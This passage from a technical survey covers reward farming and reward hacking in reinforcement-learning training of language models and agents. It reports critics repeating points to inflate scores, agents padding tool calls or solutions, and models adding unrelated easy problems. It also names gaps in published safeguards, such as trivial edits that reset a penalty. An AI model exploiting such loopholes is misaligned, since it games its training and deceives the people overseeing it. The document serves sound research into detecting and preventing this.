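| Right answers and raw process reward | 11.2% after one pass, then worse |
| Right answers and normalised process reward | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
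| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies stopped the collapse, but the process reward then added little to what the model learned from right answers alone. Across six models, using Clip and Delta together raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points in five and lowered it by 0.4 in the sixth. With some randomness in word choice, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

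### Scoring a solution by its worst step

People also use process reward models to choose the best of several finished solutions. For that purpose they usually compare the lowest step score in each solution, because one wrong step can ruin the rest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the same idea to training. If w is the position of the worst of n steps, the return from step t is

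min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it. The four-step solution in the example above has a minimum of 0.7. Adding ten copies of its third step keeps the minimum at 0.7, while adding the nonsense steps lowers it to 0.2.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from a real training run. The first three steps plan the work, and four of the other six are wrong and so have negative scores. When the algorithm adds up the scores, the planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solving step gets negative credit. Training then makes planning more likely and solving less likely, until the model only plans. With the minimum rule, all nine steps get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most.

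In practice they use a smooth version of the rule, which multiplies each score r_i by a weight:

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

The sum runs over all the steps, so the weights add up to 1, and low scores get larger weights. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight. If T is too large, padding a solution with good steps can raise its total again. Take a solution with one bad step that scores −0.5 and one good step that scores 0.9. With T at 1, its total is −0.22, but nine more good steps with the same score raise it to 0.50. With T at 0.1, the total is −0.5 with or without the extra steps.

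In experiments on three base models, training that added up the scores collapsed almost at once. With the minimum rule, process rewards alone reached the same accuracy as training on right answers in about 30% of the steps. The best model was trained with process rewards plus checked answers for a tenth of its problems.

The rule didn't stop every kind of exploitation. Some models cut their solutions to a single step or to none, and preventing the single-step case required a different baseline for judging whether a step did better than expected. Long, highly repetitive solutions also caused a sudden collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted them as correct. So rewarding correct answers alone doesn't discourage repetition.

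### A scorer that looks for loops

A designer can also tell the scorer to watch for repetition. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, where they trained a model on a single competition problem whose answer is 117. Another language model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The exact answer earned 1 regardless of the milestones.

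They warn that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. The scorer therefore marked solutions that went in circles without reaching the exact answer as loops and subtracted 0.3 from their reward. A solution that reached the first three milestones and then looped would earn 0 instead of 0.20, since the reward couldn't fall below zero.

This is a warning from the designers, and the paper doesn't measure how often the model looped or what would have happened without the marker. Each milestone also counted only once per solution, so repeating a step would have earned nothing unless it misled the scorer.

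Their measurements are more encouraging for process rewards. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on right answers alone, and 92.2% after training with the milestones. They chose increasing rewards for the milestones because they feared that equal rewards would lead the model to stop after a few easy steps.

One version of the model, which Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the right answer, collected partial credit but never gave the exact answer. With the milestone rewards, its average reward rose to about 0.6. A solution earns that much by reaching all five milestones or by giving the near miss of 118. This wasn't farming, because the exact answer would have earned more and the model apparently couldn't find it.

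### Critics that repeated themselves

The same problem can affect models that judge other models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained critics that read two responses, wrote a critique and chose the better response. A critic can easily pick the better response for a bad reason. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers therefore gave the critics a process reward for critiques that resembled a human's.

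At first, the process reward depended on *recall*, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. The critics learned to list as many points as they could. The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the critic's points that match the human's. Late in long training runs, the critics began to repeat identical critiques. Their responses became very long and their process reward climbed, while their choices got worse.

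Repeating a good point could raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy. Suppose the human makes two points, and the critic makes one of them along with three irrelevant ones. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4, and F1 is 0.33. If the critic writes its one good point ten times, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61, which is above the 0.5 that a critique needed to earn the reward.

Each response could earn this process reward only once, but this cap didn't help because repetition inflated the score that determined the reward. The researchers responded by instructing the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. They saw the behaviour in their own training runs, but they give no figures for how common it was or how well the fix worked.

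### Running the same test again

Models that use tools can repeat commands as well as sentences. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software and do other tasks by typing commands. Each attempt goes through stages, such as reproducing a fault and checking the repair. The agent earns a reward for completing the task, plus a smaller reward for each stage that meets its requirements. A language model judges whether some of those requirements are met.

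A stage might require the agent to repeatedly try to fix a fault and test the result. The researchers point out that an agent could run the same test command several times and mislead the judge into approving the stage. As with the critics, the repeats earn nothing individually but help the agent get a single reward.

Their answer is a set of fixed rules that can only subtract reward. The rules penalise an agent when it:

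- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- runs a command that does nothing, such as a pause
- runs a command that only prints fixed text
- writes a script that only prints fixed text
- takes a step in the middle of the task without using any tool
- runs a command again within a stage when it has changed nothing in between

The agent can't farm the rules because following them earns nothing. In a successful attempt, a step in an approved stage normally earns 1.5, and a step that breaks a rule gets −1. The agent attempts each problem many times, and the stage rewards and penalties apply only if all attempts fail or at least three-quarters succeed. Otherwise, the agent earns reward only for completing the task, so it gains nothing by misleading the judge.

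The repeated test command is a hypothetical example, but the researchers also measured what happened without the rules. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model twice, for 30 steps each time.

| | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems solved | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| Repeated commands | almost none | 66.8% more than before training |
| Total tool calls | | 18.7% more than with the rules |

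Without the rules, the agent filled its attempts with commands that printed fixed text or reread the same files. It still solved a larger share of problems than the 44.0% it solved before training, so farming slowed its progress without stopping it. This is good evidence that such repetition happens in practice, though it comes from one comparison in a short training run.

The rules may also have gaps. The last one stops applying once the agent changes something, so an agent could presumably avoid it by making a trivial edit between test runs. The Stanford code-repair controller had a similar gap, because every edit made its testing bonus available again.

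### Searching without reading

A research agent can call a search tool without using the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this *tool-call hacking* in *Proof-of-Use*. They studied agents that answer questions with several tools, including a web search that returns short snippets and a browser that opens the pages. Such agents usually earn reward for correct answers and correct formatting, including well-formed tool calls.

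One agent, trained with an enlarged set of tools, made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. In another test, the researchers replaced the text a tool returned with the single word "content". An agent trained in the usual way often continued as if it had found what it was looking for.

The 94.6% figure is measured, but it isn't clear evidence of farming, because the agent earned no bonus for each search. The researchers' explanation is that searching happened to lead to rewards early in training and the agent then stuck with it. Relying on snippets could also be reasonable for easy questions, although the researchers consider many of the searches redundant. Their test with the empty result is better evidence that something was wrong, but they give only one example and no rate.

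One method requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the result was helpful and, if so, to cite it. A valid statement scores 1 and an invalid one scores -1. The agent receives the average score over all its steps instead of the sum, so making more calls can't push this reward above 1.

A second reward tests whether the agent depends on its sources. If the agent has called a result helpful, the training program swaps the cited text for something irrelevant, measures the agent's confidence again, and rewards the agent if its confidence falls. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a language model judged 67.2% of the new agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7% for the agent that relied on web search.

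### The boat race in text

The boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a more controlled test, because stepping back and forth onto one arrow earns the same reward as sailing around the track. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them, without training the models on them first. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. Each episode lasted 50 steps.

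The last two rows of the table come from the rules of the original game. Progress is clockwise steps minus anticlockwise steps, and the agent can't see it.

| Agent | Reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Perfect sailing | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect stepping back and forth | 25 | 0 |

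Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the track almost perfectly. GPT-5-mini tended to fall into a loop. In one episode, it spent every step after step 36 moving between two cells, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

Çağatan and Zhao treat this as reward hacking, but the rewards don't fit that description very well. GPT-5-mini earned less than half of what it would have earned from a steady loop, and the model that sailed properly earned more than twice as much. The two lowest-scoring models earned far less than they could have by either looping or sailing properly. These models seem to have been confused about what to do at least as much as they were exploiting a loophole.

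Qwen3-235B-Instruct did better when its prompt included an instruction to complete laps. Its progress rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its reward from −19.9 to 6.8, but it remained well behind the Thinking version, which did not get this instruction. The worry that the boat race is unfair to the agent applies here too, since the models without this instruction received only a grid.

The text version of the game in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) states the rewards, which are the same as in the original, and instructs the model to maximize its total over 20 steps. A model that follows these instructions perfectly could still step back and forth, because doing so returns 10, the same as the intended behavior.

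A good score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a gridworld that tests whether an agent avoids interfering with its own off switch, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and had walked straight into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the gridworlds, including the boat race. Overall, training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden measure of what the designers wanted, and sometimes made it worse. The models were already capable enough to find a rewarding behaviour quickly, and they settled into it before trying the intended one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and more precise credit for individual steps didn't change this. This is unsurprising in the boat race, where a model that has learned to step back and forth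 would earn no more visible reward by sailing the course.

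## Does it help to pay side rewards only when the task succeeds?

A side reward is dangerous mainly because the agent can keep it without finishing the task. *Outcome gating* removes that option by giving side rewards only in runs that reach the goal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes the general rule as

R = R_goal + g(R_goal) · (R_aux1 + R_aux2 + …)

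where R_goal is the reward for the task and the R_aux terms are the side rewards. The gate g is near 0 when the agent fails and opens when it succeeds. A *hard* gate is either 0 or 1, while a *smooth* gate opens gradually as the result gets closer to correct.

### The lamp behind a gate

With a hard gate in the lamp room, the agent receives its lamp rewards only if it goes through the door before time runs out. The table shows undiscounted returns over 200 steps.

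| Policy | No gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Flick the switch until time runs out | 100 | 0 |
| Go straight to the door | 15 | 15 |
| Switch the lamp on once, then go to the door | 16 | 16 |
| Flick the switch for 180 steps, then go to the door | 105 | 105 |

Giving side rewards only when the task succeeds makes farming without finishing worthless. But the best policy is still to collect 90 lamp rewards and then leave. Any two policies that always reach the door keep all their side rewards, so the success condition can't change which of them earns more.

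With discounting and no time limit, the result depends on when the agent gets the lamp rewards. If it gets them all at the door, each lap adds 1 to the total but delays the whole total by two steps. At γ = 0.99, the agent does best by flicking 35 times and then leaving, which is worth 20.65, compared with 13.09 for the designer's plan. If the training code instead credits each reward to the step that earned it, there is no best policy, because one more lap always brings the return closer to 50.25, but an agent that never leaves gets nothing.

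A designer who wants the agent to leave promptly therefore also has to limit how much side reward it can collect in a successful run, for instance with a cap.

### An agent that searched but got worse

Verma trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main part of its five-part reward was F1, which measured the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct answer. The model also earned reward for *grounding*, meaning that its answer drew on the passages it had found, and lost reward for making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed commands. At first, Verma used a weighted sum of these parts as the reward.

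After 500 training steps, 26.8% of the agent's answers exactly matched the correct answer. By step 1,000, its training score had reached about 0.50, but only 19.9% of its answers matched. The run collapsed around step 1,302, with responses hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again.

This was reward hacking, but probably not farming. Verma writes that the agent learned to "search a lot", yet the training record shows about one search per question at step 1,000. The grounding reward was also capped. The agent seems to have learned to give answers that looked well supported, whether or not they were right.

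Verma replaced the sum with a smooth gate:

g = F1 · σ(F1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the hacking then stopped.

This formula gates the penalties as well as the rewards. An agent that gives a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for excess searches, so it has no reason to stop searching when it can't answer a question.

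The evidence for the gate is suggestive at best. It comes from one author's runs on one or a few graphics processors. In a later comparison, a version without the gate did not collapse, though its results were worse, so the missing gate probably wasn't the only cause of the original collapse. The measurements are also unreliable. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma calculates that establishing a difference of 5 points takes about 16 training runs of each version.

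### Hard or smooth?

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, using a method that an earlier version of the paper called Posterior-GRPO. The model receives a reward of 1 for correct formatting and another 1 if its program passes every test. A separate neural network scores the model's reasoning between 0 and 1, and the model receives this score only if the program passes.

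This hard gate worked better than two alternatives over 500 training steps. When the reasoning score was added without a gate, it rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the model's programming stopped improving. A smooth gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than no gate.

Verma prefers a smooth gate because it still gives an almost-correct answer some credit for grounding. This reason is theoretical, whereas Fan and colleagues measured the difference, though on another task. In their smooth version, a program that failed one test in ten could still receive 90% of its reasoning score.

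Across four programming benchmarks, the model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on test results and formatting alone, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score. The training algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so the reasoning score can still help it tell attempts apart when they all pass the tests.

The model also gains little by farming before it finishes, because each program earns only one reasoning score, no matter how many steps the reasoning has. On one benchmark, its responses were 23.4% shorter than those of the model trained without the score.

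### Building the outcome into every step

Fan and colleagues need tests that show whether a program works. When no such check is available, a designer can try to estimate success instead. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call their version *conditional reward modelling*. They train a network to estimate h(t), the probability that a solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that all the earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is

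r_t = log(1 − h(t))

and the rewards for a solution with T steps add up to log S, where

S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

is the estimated probability that the final answer is right.

If h is 0.1 at each of four steps, S is 0.66 and the total reward is −0.42. The total falls to −0.52 after ten more steps with h at 0.01. As with the Clip method, no step can earn a positive reward, so repeating a step can't raise the total.

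The formula comes from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential and no discount. But when Zhang and colleagues train without checking answers, there is no task reward to preserve, and they don't reset the potential to 0 at the end. The model is therefore trained only to increase the leftover potential that Grześ warned about. This is deliberate, because the leftover is high when the answer is probably right.

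The table compares several rewards used to train the same 7-billion-parameter model. It gives the model's accuracy with each reward on 500 competition problems (MATH500) and on the harder AIME 2024 exam.

| Reward during training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule | 76.0% | 26.6% |
| Conditional reward | 77.8% | 43.3% |
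| Checked answers only | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| Conditional reward and checked answers | 80.4% | 33.3% |

Under the ordinary process reward, the model's reward rose sharply while its accuracy collapsed. Its responses also scored close to 1 on a 0-to-1 measure of repeated phrases. Neither happened with the conditional reward.

AIME has only 30 problems, so the score of 43.3%, which looks like a huge improvement, means 13 correct answers. The drop to 10 after adding checked answers is probably noise. The difference in repetition is more convincing than the exact ranking. The method still relies on a learned estimate, so a model could keep its reward without solving the problem if it found steps that the network wrongly rated as safe.

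### When every run fails

Verma also discusses agents that fill in web forms. A designer might reward such an agent for opening the right page, filling in fields, reaching the review page and submitting the form. Verma warns that if every step earns its own reward, the agent will fill in fields repeatedly and never submit. The book presents this as a general failure and gives no figures.

A hard gate, which gives side rewards only when the task succeeds, would stop the agent from gaining by farming them instead of finishing the task. But if the agent never completes the task, such as submitting a form, it gets no side rewards and has nothing to learn from. In NetHack, for example, a hard gate would withhold the rewards for descending through the dungeon until the agent had brought back the amulet.

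Verma's answer is to divide the rewards into three classes:

- *Always-on* rewards and penalties cover valid commands, safety and repeated actions, and apply even when the task fails.
- *Verified-progress* rewards require a check that the state has really changed, for example that the fields contain the correct values.
- *Goal-gated* rewards, such as those for efficiency, require success or verified progress.

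The corresponding formula is

R = R_terminal + R_format + R_safety − R_loop + g · (R_efficiency + R_path + R_optional)

where R_terminal is the reward for completing the task, R_loop is a penalty for repetition and R_path rewards a good route. Verma recommends a smooth gate early in training and a hard one once the agent sometimes succeeds.

Giving side rewards for verified progress keeps some feedback available, but it also lets an agent that fills in the form correctly collect them without submitting it. Checking the state doesn't prevent repetition either. Unless a one-shot flag limits each field to one reward, the agent could clear a correct field and fill it in again for another.

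### Milestones in failed runs

Two methods from 2026 give credit for progress even when the agent fails. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate Android apps from screenshots. Their method, ADMIRE, uses a language model to turn a successful run into a list of milestones, such as clicking the search button. ADMIRE updates the list when the agent finds a better route.

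A smaller network compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the two are similar enough, the agent earns a bonus and a pointer moves to the following milestone. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn this bonus. In a failed run that reaches k of K milestones, every step earns k/K, and the steps that reach milestones also earn a smaller bonus.

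The agent can't collect a bonus twice for the same entry on the list, because the pointer never moves back. The matching is 81.3% accurate on 500 labelled pairs, so a repeated action could perhaps match two entries with similar wording.

The k/K reward does recur. In a failed 20-step run that reaches three of four milestones, the agent gets 0.75 on every step, including useless ones. The algorithm compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in a group of attempts. It doesn't add the rewards up, which would let the agent gain by taking extra steps. The milestone rewards also start with a weight of 0.3, so a step in a failed run can earn at most 0.45, while each step in a successful run apparently gets the full outcome reward of 1. Finishing the task therefore still earns more. But when every attempt fails, the idle steps in the best one get credit along with the useful steps.

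On 116 Android tasks, the larger of two models succeeded 44.0% of the time with ADMIRE, 39.7% with a reward for success alone and 32.8% before training. Removing the k/K reward from failed runs hurt more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried, which suggests that credit for failed runs matters. But ADMIRE doesn't entirely avoid the problem of rare success, because it needs one successful run of a task before it can list its milestones.

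Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduce the other method, BEACON, in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. When they trained a small model on final success alone in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, 39% to 47% of its attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task. A hard gate would give no side reward for that progress.

BEACON divides each run into segments that end at milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it. An action d steps before a milestone earns the milestone's reward multiplied by 0.95^d, even if the run later fails. The algorithm compares these rewards with those of other attempts that reached at least as many milestones. It then adds a second comparison, based on whether the whole task succeeded.

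Here an agent could apparently get credit for the same milestone twice, because the published algorithm counts every step on which its detector fires and has no rule against repeats. For example, an agent that has picked up a mug it needs to heat could put the mug down and pick it up again, reaching a "second milestone" in two steps. If a milestone is worth 1, those steps earn an average of 0.975 each. An agent that takes five steps to heat the mug earns an average of 0.905 per step for its second milestone, so the comparison between segments would favour the agent that put the mug down.

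The comparison based on final success has the opposite effect, and it was essential in ALFWorld. The small model succeeded in 91.4% of tasks with the full BEACON method, 72.8% when trained on final success alone, and only 23.4% when BEACON lacked this comparison. Wang and colleagues explain that without it, the agent can learn actions that reach milestones but lead to failure. Farming would fit that description, but they don't report how often agents repeated a milestone. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where reaching milestones leads more directly to success, removing the comparison lowered the success rate only from 75.6% to 67.9%.

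## How can a designer catch farming before or during training?

A designer could spot the mug loop in BEACON without training an agent, by checking whether any sequence of actions returns to its starting point and earns reward on the way. For a small task, a computer can check this exactly.

### Searching for a loop before training

The designer can draw the task as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another, labeled with the action's reward. If the rewards around a loop of arrows add up to more than zero, the agent may have a reason to farm.

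This is the lamp room with only four states, which shortens the walk to the door to one step:

| From | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Off (at the switch, lamp off) | On (at the switch, lamp on) | 1 |
| On | Off | 0 |
| Off or On | Door (beside the door) | 0 |
| Door | End | 15 |

Anyone can see the loop here, but a graph with thousands of states needs an algorithm. The *Bellman–Ford algorithm* looks for the cheapest route from a starting state to every other state, so the designer first reverses the signs, turning a reward of 1 into a cost of −1. The search then works as follows:

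1. Set the cost of reaching the starting state to 0 and every other cost to infinity.
2. In each round, check every arrow. If the previous round's cost for the state it leaves, plus the cost of the arrow, is less than the current cost of the state it enters, lower that cost.
3. With n states, do n − 1 rounds. A route that visits no state twice has at most n − 1 arrows, so without a profitable loop the costs have now settled.
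4. Do one more round. If any cost still falls, the graph contains a loop with a negative cost, which means a positive reward.

| Round | Off | On | Door | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | ∞ |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −15 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −16 |
| 4 (check) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −16 |

Two costs fall in the fourth round, so there is a profitable loop. The designer finds it by tracing which arrow last lowered each cost. The arrow from On lowered the cost of Off, and the arrow from Off lowered the cost of On, so those two arrows form the loop. If switching the lamp off lost a point, the costs would settle at 0, −1, −1 and −16, and the check would find no profitable loop.

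*ViStep-RL* (2026) calls a reward *loop-neutral* if the rewards around every loop add up to zero. It proves that a reward that depends only on a progress score before and after each step is loop-neutral only if it equals the change in some function h of that score. To see why, let h(x) be the reward for moving from 0 to x. Moving back must lose h(x), or the round trip wouldn't cancel. A trip from 0 to x, on to y and back to 0 must also cancel, so the step from x to y has to earn h(y) − h(x). A designer who wants every loop to cancel with this kind of reward therefore needs undiscounted potential-based shaping.

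### How much does the best loop earn?

Bellman–Ford finds a profitable loop but doesn't look for the most profitable one. Karp's algorithm finds the highest average reward per step of any loop. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the formula as

λ = max over v of [ min over l of (D_n(v) − D_l(v)) / (n − l) ]

where n is the number of states, l runs from 0 to n − 1, and D_l(v) is the highest total reward for reaching state v in exactly l steps. The table shows these totals for the four-state room, starting from Off. A dash means that no route of that length exists.

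| Steps | Off | On | Door | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | – | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 2 | 16 |

For Off, the formula gives (2 − 0)/4 and (2 − 1)/2, both equal to 0.5. The smallest value is also 0.5 for Door, and it is 0 for End. The highest of these three is 0.5, so the best loop earns half a point per step.

A step penalty must exceed this number to stop the farming, so the designer can calculate the minimum penalty without knowing about the loop in advance. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) describes another method, by Lawler, that in effect tries out penalties. It subtracts a guess from every reward and searches for a loop with a positive total, then raises the guess if it finds one and lowers it if it doesn't.

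The running time of Karp's algorithm grows with the number of states times the number of arrows. The full lamp room has 41 states and about 80 arrows, so a computer can run the algorithm on it almost instantly.

Both searches ignore discounting and assume that each action has only one possible result. They also can't tell a bad loop from a good one. In the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, for example, the intended loop and the unwanted one earn the same reward. A person has to review the loops and decide which are part of the task.

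### When the task is too large to draw

Pokémon Red has too many states to draw, so the designer can list the rewarded events and work out what makes each one available again and how long that takes.

| Rewarded event | What makes it available again | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the lamp | Switching it off | 1 step |
| Healing in Pokémon Red | Losing health | Part of a battle |
| Hitting a target in CoastRunners | Waiting for it to reappear | One circle of the lagoon |
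| Running the tests after an edit | Making another edit | 1 step |
| Writing a new test | Nothing, since the next test is a new event | None |

It isn't enough to ask how the agent could undo the event, because some events come back by themselves and others never run out.

The designer then writes three scripts and compares their returns. The first only repeats the event, the second does the task properly, and the third farms for most of the episode before finishing the task. The comparison takes minutes and needs no learning algorithm.

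In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) used a script like this to test the scoring of a simulated online clothing shop, which language-model agents run for 30 days or more. They examined 756 trial runs and searched the code for ways to score well without running the shop well. For example, an agent that quit after 5 of 60 work periods still got full marks for attendance. They fixed each exploit, wrote a test to catch it if it came back, and added the exploit to a scripted "exploiter" that tries them all. The exploiter now scores 0.04 on average, while scripts that run the shop without exploits score between 0.46 and 0.76.

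Most of these exploits were accounting loopholes rather than farming, but a script can test a farming lap in the same way. However, a script tests only what its author has thought of. Raghuvanshi and colleagues partly made up for this by running 600 episodes of simple automated search on one task. The best episode scored 0.40, well short of the 0.72 pass mark.

### What to record during training

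These checks will miss some loops, so the designer also has to watch the agent as it learns. The total reward can't reveal farming, because it rises during training whether the extra reward comes from the task or from a loop. The table shows what a designer could record for three agents in the undiscounted lamp room.

| Per episode | Designer's plan | Farms until time runs out | Farms, then leaves |
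|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 16 | 100 | 105 |
| Reward from the lamp | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward from the door | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Number of lamp rewards | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Length in steps | 21 | 200 | 200 |
| Reaches the door | yes | no | yes |

The agent that follows the plan earns the least total reward of the three. A designer can use the success rate to catch the agent that never leaves, but not the one that leaves late. Counting lamp rewards catches both, provided the designer decided beforehand that one per episode was normal. Where the normal number isn't obvious, people can supply it. In Pokémon Red, the Bulbasaur agents' constant healing stood out when they were compared with skilled human players. Mudireddy and Patibandla similarly counted loop episodes by logging visits to each position.

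Recording each part of the reward takes little effort if the code returns the parts separately. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote rewards for simulated robots and was required to return the parts this way. The system tracked every part at intervals during training, along with a separate measure of success at the task. Ma, Liang and colleagues point out that the success measure alone doesn't show why a reward works or fails.

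Even separate totals can hide what the agent is doing. A contact reward of 100 could come from a robot that leans on the ball for 100 steps or from one that taps it 100 times. Lee and colleagues therefore also had an AI model review recordings of the trained robots. On four humanoid tasks, their robots scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for robots trained with Eureka, which used only the numbers. One Eureka robot threw a package to its destination when the instructions were to push it. Success rates were similar, so a designer who checked only those would have missed the difference. Another AI model gave the scores for following instructions, so they depend on its judgement.

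Increasing episode length is a useful warning sign of farming in language models. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models to solve maths problems with a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average score of the steps and 60% to a verdict on the solution. The reward and the number of steps rose together throughout training. When solutions get longer, a designer can read some of them to check whether they are padded, since a model may also need more steps for harder problems.

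A reward that reaches its maximum very quickly is also suspicious. Some of the *ScalePRM* models did this within 50 to 100 training steps when the reward depended only on the final verdict and there were no format rules. They had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that they could solve.

How often the agent chooses to end the task is also worth plotting, as with the Stanford code-repair controllers, which almost stopped terminating.

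A designer should measure success without using the reward code, because any mistake in that code would also affect the measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Fixed rules recorded every use of an exploit, separately from the reward. The 12 language models tested used at least one exploit in 17.2% of trajectories on average, and won 52.1% of the games in which they didn't cheat. The planted exploits weren't repeatable rewards, but a designer could plant one of those and count how often the agent collects it.

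### Loops that earn nothing

An agent that keeps repeating an action may be stuck rather than farming a reward. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that repeat a tool call and get back exactly the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history. When the system summarised older parts of the history to save space, the figure rose to 57.3%.

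To find out why, the researchers took 300 of these histories and deleted the record of the agent's latest call. The agent repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in. No reward was involved, and the agent apparently repeated the call because it had lost track of what it had done.

Across six models, runs with loops failed 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for runs without them. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, because a hard task could cause both. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats, it looped in only 6.1% of tasks, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of a larger version rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

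The fault can also lie in the software around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without a reliable limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. One program keeps requesting a plan from a model until it receives one it can parse. Changing the reward wouldn't help, because the program needs a limit on retries.

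As a quick first check, a designer can look at the log of separate rewards. If the agent collects nothing on its laps, it isn't farming. Any reward it does collect could still be accidental, because a confused agent wandering around the lamp room may hit the switch now and then.

A stronger test is to remove the reward, retrain the agent from scratch, and see whether the loop disappears. Retraining matters because an agent that has already learned the loop may keep repeating it without the reward. When Pleines and colleagues did this with the healing reward, their faster Squirtle agents almost stopped healing, so the reward had clearly caused most of the healing. Each version needs several training runs because only some runs fall into a loop.

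This test shows whether the reward causes the loop, but not whether looping is the agent's best option. Metoyer's key-dropping agents would presumably stop looping if picking up the key relieved no need, but finishing the task would already have earned them more than looping did.

### Rejecting suspicious experience

A training program can also try to block exploits automatically. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method called MCVL, which works with agents that store their past experience and learn from it repeatedly.

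The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no exploits. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and an estimate Q of future return. When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL does the following:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without.
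2. It runs both copies for n steps, in the real environment or a model of it.
3. It scores each run with the original agent's current estimates, using the predicted rewards r̂ rather than the observed ones:

   r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r̂_(n−1) + γ^n Q

4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode. Otherwise it stores the experience as usual.

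The training in step 1 has to be long enough to change the copy's behaviour. A version that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent exploits, because by the time the behaviour changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the exploit.

The researchers tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs in each. In all seven, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned the exploits. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

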